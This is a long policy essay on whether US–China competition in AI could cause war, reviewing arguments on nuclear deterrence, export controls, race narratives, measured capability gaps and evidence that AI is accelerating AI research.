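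A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, because it affects only a government that breaks it. In the same example, a penalty of 60 would still leave the aggressive government with a gain of 40, so it would go ahead. A penalty of 100 or more would stop it. The penalty must be at least as large as what the most aggressive plausible government would gain, and a decisive strategic advantage could make that gain enormous.

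Damage to America's reputation would probably be too small a penalty to deter it from breaking a promise to an adversary. Voters might not punish a president for doing so, and other countries might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest therefore consider placing large numbers of American AI chips in a country that America does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if America attacked America's rival. To avoid losing the chips, America would have to overpower the host and the rival at once.

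Some of Patell and Guest's other ideas would make an attack harder to carry out. One is "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. China would have to be sure that nobody could fool the sensors, that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal, and that America was not secretly building others. A weapon that shuts itself off inside Chinese airspace would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its own location. Patell and Guest think America is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today.

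More modest steps are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could insist on consultation before any first strike. It could also tighten the exceptions that let a president delay telling its intelligence committees about a covert operation, or tell only a small group of senior members. Patell and Guest think each of these steps is weak on its own, but that several together might reassure a rival unsure of America's power and intentions. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might lead China to think such weapons were close.

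Patell and Guest also point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. This conflicts with the rest of the strategy. Amodei hopes the democracies can turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", and Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China the means of catching up for as long as possible. The better they succeed, the longer China would have to rely on America's assurances.

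## The view that the risk of war is overstated

China would depend less on American assurances if no lead in AI could leave it defenceless. In his chapter for Sarah Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that no lead could do this, because a country that can still destroy some of its enemy's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's AI is. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues looked at a wider range of ways AI might cause a major war and thought all of them unlikely. Kreps accepts that AI competition is dangerous, but blames the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives and concludes that faster progress might be safer.

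### Why a lead in AI would not disarm a nuclear power

Fearon says nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population only 7 percent the size of America's and 2 percent the size of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has been unable to make it give them up. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AI would still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

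To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against the ones that survived. Fearon thinks even superintelligence would probably provide neither. A state launching a first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same moment, with thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned. It could not rehearse the whole attack on the real target, so it could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

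A simple calculation illustrates how hard it would be to destroy an entire nuclear arsenal. China has about 600 warheads, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, six warheads would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 400. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate above 99.98 percent against each warhead. In reality the attempts would not be independent, since one submarine carries many warheads and one flaw in a command network could disable many weapons. An attacker would therefore gain most from finding a weakness that the weapons share.

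This makes cyberattacks the most plausible exception. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is also sceptical about AI's effect on war, but regards hacking as the area where AGI might most outperform people. It adds that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even during the war in Ukraine. Fearon expects an attack on command systems to work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect these systems from other networks and rely on random codes printed on paper.

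Defenders have other ways to make a first strike harder. Decoys multiply the number of targets. If a commander privately tosses a coin to choose between plans, a rival's AI cannot predict his choice before he gives the order. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines throughout the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine-hunters could not follow.

Missile defence would face similar problems. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its enemy's territory in advance. Fearon notes that traffickers move huge volumes of drugs across borders, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia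 to attack its airfields.

He admits that AI capable of brainwashing leaders and officers might defeat all these measures, but he finds this fanciful and thinks nuclear deterrence would then be among the lesser problems. He also argues that debates cannot guide policy if they assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, because someone can always imagine a new ability that defeats the latest countermeasure.

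### Whether defenders could respond in time

Countermeasures help only if they are ready before the attacker's new weapons are. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that America began building the first of its new missile submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly sped up science, a rival might find weaknesses faster than such programmes could fix them.

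The attacker would be slow too, because it would need factories, production and training to turn an idea into a weapon. Decoys and paper codes take less time to prepare than a submarine. Software-only attacks are the greatest threat to defenders, because a rival could use them almost as soon as it had written them.

Some of the countermeasures would themselves be dangerous. A missile that accepts no signals after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. If Americans found a Chinese nuclear weapon hidden in one of their cities, the discovery could start the war China had hoped to deter. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could temporarily increase the risks. He is more convincing about the outcome of such a contest than about how safely states would reach it.

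### Which wars remain possible

Nuclear weapons do not rule out war between states that have them. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Taiwan is one of his examples, and he thinks AI could help China find and disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island.

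His argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first states to use AI well in battle might make similar gains. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground within range of better sensors and weapons. Widespread hacking might also make governments more cautious, since none could be sure that its own systems would work. But a government that did not suspect it had been hacked could be as overconfident as Rendall and colleagues fear.

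Fearon expects the worst effects of AI to come from terrorism, laboratory accidents and propaganda. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he thinks more than one of the world's eight billion people would obviously try. AI could also help small groups spread distrust until governments struggled to act. The United States and China have a common interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But the biological research involved also has enormous peaceful benefits, which makes it much harder to control.

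### Six possible routes to war

Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak (2025), in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, consider dangers that nuclear deterrence alone might not prevent. All four were researchers at RAND, an American research institute. They argue that the things that have restrained past conflicts still apply. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises limit mistakes. These restraints apply to some of the six routes better than to others:

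- A state whose AI gave it a large military or economic advantage might see new opportunities for aggression. Nuclear deterrence is a strong restraint here if the target has nuclear weapons.
- A state might start a preventive war to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage. Deterrence applies here too, and Mueller adds that China may be content to let America reach AGI first, copy its work and then put it to better use.
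- AI might make aggression cheaper in lives and equipment, though it would not make nuclear retaliation any less costly.
- If AI caused economic and social upheaval, leaders might start a conflict abroad to deflect anger at home. The main restraint is their own caution.
- AI might take military action that nobody intended. Mueller thinks the historical evidence is strong that wars do not start by accident, since a government still has to decide to fight.
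- AI might give leaders false information or push them towards using force. The main safeguard is human oversight.

In his own chapter, Mueller explains that AI competition will lead to war only if it gives a leader a motive to attack and the leader decides that attacking is worth the risk. Arguments that AI will make governments fearful or ambitious deal only with the motive. Mueller expects leaders to keep avoiding major wars because the harm is so clear, but he is less confident about small or secret attacks, which look safer and can lead to larger ones.

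The danger of bad advice from AI is no longer just hypothetical. In spring 2026 the American military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, quotes a source who told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry paid less attention to the incident than to imaginary disasters. An interception might not have led to war, and only one source says that war was close. Still, the military reportedly prepared to act against a nuclear power because of a chatbot's error.

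Human oversight is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. AI Frontiers argues that no political leader would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but that AI could still mislead the people who do decide. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could reinforce leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis.

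### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps thinks states are most likely to blunder into war while they know powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are to it. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants to shorten the period, provided governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of compute in use. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and predict, for example, how an opponent would interpret a blockade. Rivals whose simulations gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

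The history of the Cold War supports only part of this argument. Uncertainty made its early years more dangerous, and AI Frontiers says that a mistaken American belief in a Soviet missile lead contributed to the Cuban crisis. But by 1962 both superpowers had possessed nuclear weapons for 13 years, so acquiring them had not ended the uncertainty. Reaching AGI sooner might likewise just make the dangerous years come earlier.

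Brundage sees speed itself as the problem. He does not reply to Kreps by name, but his chapter in the same collection describes companies that already cut corners to keep up with one another. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers often had only days or weeks with a new model, but two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage also wants openness, but through agreed standards and inspections. He notes that past agreements of this kind took years to negotiate.

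Kreps and Brundage disagree mainly about whether countries racing at full speed would let each other see what they were doing. Kreps admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own. Delaney thinks more openness would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country might become more afraid if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

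Fearon's older work on bargaining gives another reason to doubt that faster progress is safer. In its worked example, the declining state fought only when its chances of winning fell quickly. Faster progress could therefore reduce the risk of misjudgement but make preventive war more tempting, unless both sides advanced at about the same rate.

### What leaders believe about AI

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders may think otherwise. Mueller argues that peace depends less on AI's real abilities than on what leaders expect of it. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought that American AI would soon find all of China's submarines would have the same motive to act as one who was right. Mueller recalls that Japan launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of desperation about its position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that the mere impression that a rival can locate one's nuclear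 weapons could undermine deterrence.

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent in three years still faces its rival's whole arsenal today, so the fear makes waiting look worse without making an attack safer. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side already suspects that the other is about to fire. Rendall and colleagues agree that unjustified fears could then make states "quick on the trigger". Exaggerated beliefs about AI would therefore be most dangerous when another dispute had already brought two countries close to war.

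Such beliefs seem to be common. China has deterred the United States with only about 16 percent as many warheads, but AI Frontiers says policymakers treat falling behind in AI as total defeat. To help avert attacks, Mueller warns whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He admits that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it, because bold claims attract investors.

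### How the events of 2026 bear on these arguments

The war with Iran tested whether AI could help a much stronger country find hidden weapons. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and Israel hit thousands more. But according to AI Frontiers, the war then became a months-long search, in which Iranians tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. Iran's missiles did not carry nuclear warheads. Against a country with nuclear missiles, the attacker could lose several cities even if the search lasted only a few hours. The war therefore supports Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike, although it tested the AI of early 2026, not superintelligence.

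Progress in AI has weakened Kreps's argument more. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, and Brundage predicted something like it by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI coding agents were so important in building new AI that Rendall and colleagues thought an intelligence explosion was arguably in its early stages. If AGI is only a few years away, the uncertain period that Kreps fears will be short anyway, and governments have less reason to shorten it by speeding up AI development. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes.

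Fearon says his case does not depend on when AGI arrives, though he accepts that an early arrival could cause more panic. He expected AI to do very well at clearly defined problems, such as chess and protein folding, and to struggle with one-off events that nobody can test in advance. Programming and much of the work of finding software flaws are clearly defined problems. Better coding agents do little to help an attacker destroy every submarine at once, but they make it more urgent for nuclear powers to isolate their command systems.

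## The view that talk of a race and efforts to contain China are the danger

If peace depends on what leaders expect of AI, as Mueller argues, people who tell governments they are in a race for world domination may be making war more likely. Several Western critics accuse American technology companies and officials of doing this. They argue that China is not running the race Washington describes, but that American policy could push it into one. The Chinese government also condemns American attempts to hold it back, but it does so because it wants to lead in AI and denies that any country has the right to decide who may have advanced technology.

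### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, is one of the main critics of the race story. In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using fear of China to justify it. In a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

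The evidence comes mostly from Chinese plans and budgets. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, mainly to raise growth and cope with demographic change. On AGI, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state AGI project would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

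Chinese companies compete more on low cost and wide use. Many let anyone download their models, which wins them users and goodwill abroad. According to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a release from the state newspaper Global Times, more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers have adopted AI and over 600 million people use generative AI.

China is partly forced into this restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little money to bet everything on ever larger models. Their priorities could change if they got more of either. But China's leaders may also see little need for a race. At a Washington event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations, since in Xi Jinping's place he would find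 the American lead "nearly intolerable". One possible answer, from AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), is that Chinese policymakers care far more about putting AI to use soon than about AGI.

### Who gains from the story

In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests ranging from faster building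 of data centres to looser copyright rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story of a race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage.

A company can profit from a true claim, so none of this shows that the race is imaginary. The companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic argues for tighter export controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and each says its policy would help America win. Transformer's article does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because it draws on a paper he wrote with the article's author.

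*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) puts less weight on motives. It compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it on reduced-specification Nvidia chips made for sale in China under the export controls. American officials took its success as a sign that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as proof that they had failed. In Liu and Widder's account, talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of a race.

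Their study also counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a race is almost entirely American. Xinhua celebrated R1 as having put China ahead of the United States, so Chinese state media are evidently willing to describe a race when China seems to be winning.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of a race could itself create a security dilemma, because each country would take the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. They add that a contest in which rivals keep copying one another has no finish line. The only way to win it for good would be to conquer the rival, cripple it or frighten it into permanent submission, and they think politicians who promise victory should admit this. A single anecdote suggests that the talk may already be undermining people in China who favour caution. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant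 complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules at home.

### What the Chinese government asks for

In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system". The reference to social systems means that a state should not lose access to AI because one party rules it. The ministry opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, but the description fits American export controls.

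The ministry also asks countries that supply AI to respect the buyer's sovereignty and obey its laws. Under this principle, a company that sold face recognition to a foreign police force would have to check that the country's laws allowed it, but not that those laws were just. On military AI, the ministry asks countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible, but it does not propose a ban.

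The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is milder and more practical. It no longer mentions coercive measures and refers only to reducing "technology barriers". Its thirteen points include help for developing countries with data centres, shared data, joint laboratories, and arrangements for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. The plan proposes the United Nations as the main forum and does not mention military AI.

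China has since founded an organisation to promote this programme. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding members signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. They include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The next day, Chinese government departments published a plan for wider access to data, computing power and open-source models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

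The principle of equal access serves China's interests because China cannot buy the best chips, but China does not always follow it. It responded to American export controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which also disrupts the supply chain. Chinese models that anyone can download often censor politically sensitive topics. A government without a leading AI company may still prefer China's offer to Amodei's coalition of democracies, because China does not ask it to change how it governs.

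Chinese writers differ on American restrictions. Articles on Xinhua's website accuse Washington of trying to "strangle" Chinese industry and argue that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu were less triumphant about the success of DeepSeek, which they noted still depended on Nvidia's software. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects to technological decoupling in general, arguing that even the most advanced systems build on work from many countries and that people who see every gain as the other side's loss will read defensive measures as attacks. In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, the commentator Zhang Yue accepts that both governments will keep strict limits on military AI and advanced chip design. He wants them to agree on where those limits stop, so that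 work on safety, standards and basic science can continue.

### China's ambitions and its armed forces

Defenders of American policy can point to China's own plans. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which first alarmed Washington. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but deny that it has given up on AGI. They say the state backs several routes to AGI, including large models like DeepSeek's, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI that learns from the physical world through robots and other machines. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most promising.

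This weakens the critics' main evidence. If AI can learn general skills by working in factories and cities, a policy of putting it there is compatible with seeking AGI and may even be a way of seeking it. The critics have better evidence for their claim that China is not in a sprint. A state that explores several routes without concentrating its compute on any of them does not seem to expect a decisive advantage within a few years.

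Triolo, in The Cairo Review, writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have "little or no links to China's military". But China's armed forces are clearly interested in AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent" warfare was coming, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a free-to-download American model, for military use. An army that can do this does not need close ties to the company that made the model. Triolo may therefore be right about the companies and still underestimate how much their work adds to Chinese military power. The example also shows a limit of export controls, since the model was American.

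### How containment could lead to war

Triolo thinks the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and held back work on AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke give examples of lost cooperation: the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that as the United States tightens its controls, "a cornered China will hunt for leverage", possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

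The political scientist Dale Copeland has a general theory of why this might happen, set out most fully in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals have long argued that trade prevents war because both sides would lose by fighting. Realists answer that trade makes states vulnerable because others can withhold goods they need. Copeland thinks either can be right. A state that depends on trade has a strong reason for peace while it expects the trade to continue, but if it expects others to cut off that trade, it may fight to secure what it needs before it grows weaker.

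Suppose a state gains 50 if trade continues but loses 50 if its suppliers stop selling after its economy has come to rely on them. If it went to war, it would lose 20 on balance. If the state is sure that trade will last, peace is worth 50. If it sees an even chance, peace is worth 0, which is still better than war. But if it puts the chance at only 20 percent, peace is worth −30 (20 percent of 50, less 80 percent of 50), and war is the smaller loss. This is true whenever the state puts the chance below 30 percent. A less dependent state, with only 10 to gain or lose from trade, would never choose a war that loses it 20, however pessimistic it was.

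The usual example is Japan in 1941. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which had restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. In practice this ended the oil sales, and Britain and the Dutch took similar measures. Japan had enough oil for two years at most, and less if it fought. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

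The embargo explains the timing and location of Japan's attack better than it explains Japan's expansion. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States wanted Japanese troops out of China and Indochina before trade resumed. Japan's leaders could therefore have obtained oil peacefully by withdrawing, but they were unwilling to do so. The chip controls, by contrast, are meant to slow China's progress, so it is harder to say what China could concede to end them.

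In most other ways, chips give a state less reason to fight than oil did. An army burns its oil, but a data centre can run for years on the chips it has, so an embargo would leave China further behind without stopping its AI work. That would be as alarming as running out of oil only if a lead in AI were decisive. Japan had almost no oil of its own, whereas in China Huawei is building a domestic supply chain for AI chips, which reduces the harm an embargo can do. China can also retaliate without fighting, because other countries need its rare earths, and fighting would risk nuclear war.

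China would also gain less from conquering Taiwan than Japan hoped to gain from capturing oil wells. Taiwan's chip factories rely on foreign machines, and China could not count on keeping them running after an invasion. Triolo suggests a different motive for an attack. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might attack to cut off their supply. Such a preventive war would make sense even if the factories never worked again. But Chinese leaders would have this motive only if they shared the American belief that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, and Triolo doubts they have fully thought that idea through. The critics' two warnings are therefore connected, since controls are most likely to provoke an attack on Taiwan if talk of a race has first convinced Beijing that AGI is worth a war.

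Copeland's theory also raises a problem for Americans who want to relax the controls. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. On Copeland's account, such dependence favours peace only while China expects the supply to continue. Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, although Nvidia had designed it to comply with earlier rules, and later allowed sales of the H200 with conditions. China therefore has good reason to expect another ban.

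## How fast AI is shifting power between states

All four views depend on how far ahead the United States is in AI and how fast its lead is growing, and published answers conflict. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put China's best models about 3 percent behind America's, the smallest gap on record. On 8 December, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that every Chinese model had dropped out of the world's top ten.

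### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best models (CAISI 2026). In June, the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

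Estimates of how many months Chinese AI models lag behind American ones are approximate, because companies release models weeks or months apart and a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, explains that one can count from the American model that scored just above the Chinese model or from the one that scored just below it, and the results differ.

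Gaps in percent depend even more on the choice of test. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in April. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. On an easy test, even a much weaker model gets nearly full marks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6 percent of one set of school competition maths problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 99.5 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. Developers can train on published tests, by accident or on purpose, so the unpublished test probably measures the gap better.

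Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows a similar contrast. In July, the comparison site Arena ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 at building web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best models at hacking tasks.

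The December ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Its index gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 to MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, in which unpublished questions count for 60 percent of the score and complex multi-step tasks for 55 percent. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. China had also lost its price advantage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, five times as much as an OpenAI model that scored 15 points higher.

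A strong Chinese release could reverse some of this. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, any of which might produce the next surprise. But American companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so the real gap may be wider than the gap between released models.

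### The resources behind the models

Other measures show what each country could build next, and most of them favour the United States:

- **Compute.** Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Europe, the Gulf states and everyone else share less than a fifth. These figures show where chips are, and a Chinese company may be renting chips in Malaysia.
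- **Chip production.** Taiwan makes most advanced chips, largely to American designs. In June 2025 the official in charge of American export controls told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. China's output may have grown a good deal since. China is also more exposed if supplies stop. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that $15.20 of every $1,000 spent on final goods and services in China goes to chipmakers, against $5.70 in the United States.
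- **Talent.** The Stanford index credits China with 41 percent of top AI papers. But companies now publish little of their most valuable research, and many Chinese researchers work abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, while only 28 percent worked there.
- **Money.** American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the Stanford index. A comparison of private investment leaves out Chinese state funding. Stewart puts the yearly AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at about $11 billion, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies give many models away, so revenue understates how widely people use them.
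- **Industry.** China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many of these are simple machines that use no advanced AI.
- **Armed forces.** No public figure compares the two militaries' use of AI. American forces have used it at scale in Iran. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to judge its forces from purchases, exercises and military writings.

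None of these figures covers data, including whatever China may gain from surveillance.

### Export controls and their effects

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. A company that cannot get enough of them has to train a smaller model or take longer. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, and a year later the department restricted those as well.

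US rules still let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix ran such chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips abroad.

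Smuggling is another way round the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The prices matched those of AI servers. Stewart treats the mismatch as a sign of smuggling but not proof.

The new rule seems to matter to Chinese companies. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace their Chinese ones.

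It is harder to say how much the older controls slowed China down. In June 2026, after more than three years of restrictions, GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months, which was no more than usual. Supporters of the controls can argue that China might have caught up without them, but nobody can test this.

When the gap widened in December, the new chip rule was less than three weeks old, too recent to have affected models that take months to train. American companies had also been making it harder to distill their models, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation has helped Chinese developers to keep up cheaply. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to a person familiar with the matter. The chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms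 Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the chip restrictions and the companies' safeguards. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much is due to the government and how much to the companies.

### A sudden lead from faster research

A lead of several months would become more valuable if AI sped up AI research, because the country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest. The best public evidence that this has begun comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A small team from METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between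 March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

A steady lag in months can hide a growing difference in what two countries' AI models can do. Suppose each country's models improve by one point a month, and the second country is seven months, and therefore seven points, behind. Then the leader doubles its speed. If the follower continues at one point a month, after a year it will be 19 points behind, but its lag in time will have grown only to nine and a half months, because the leader now covers the same distance in half the time. Even if the follower copies well enough to stay exactly seven months behind, the gap will double to 14 points.

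However, this estimate covers only Anthropic, and METR's figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, and METR thinks AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

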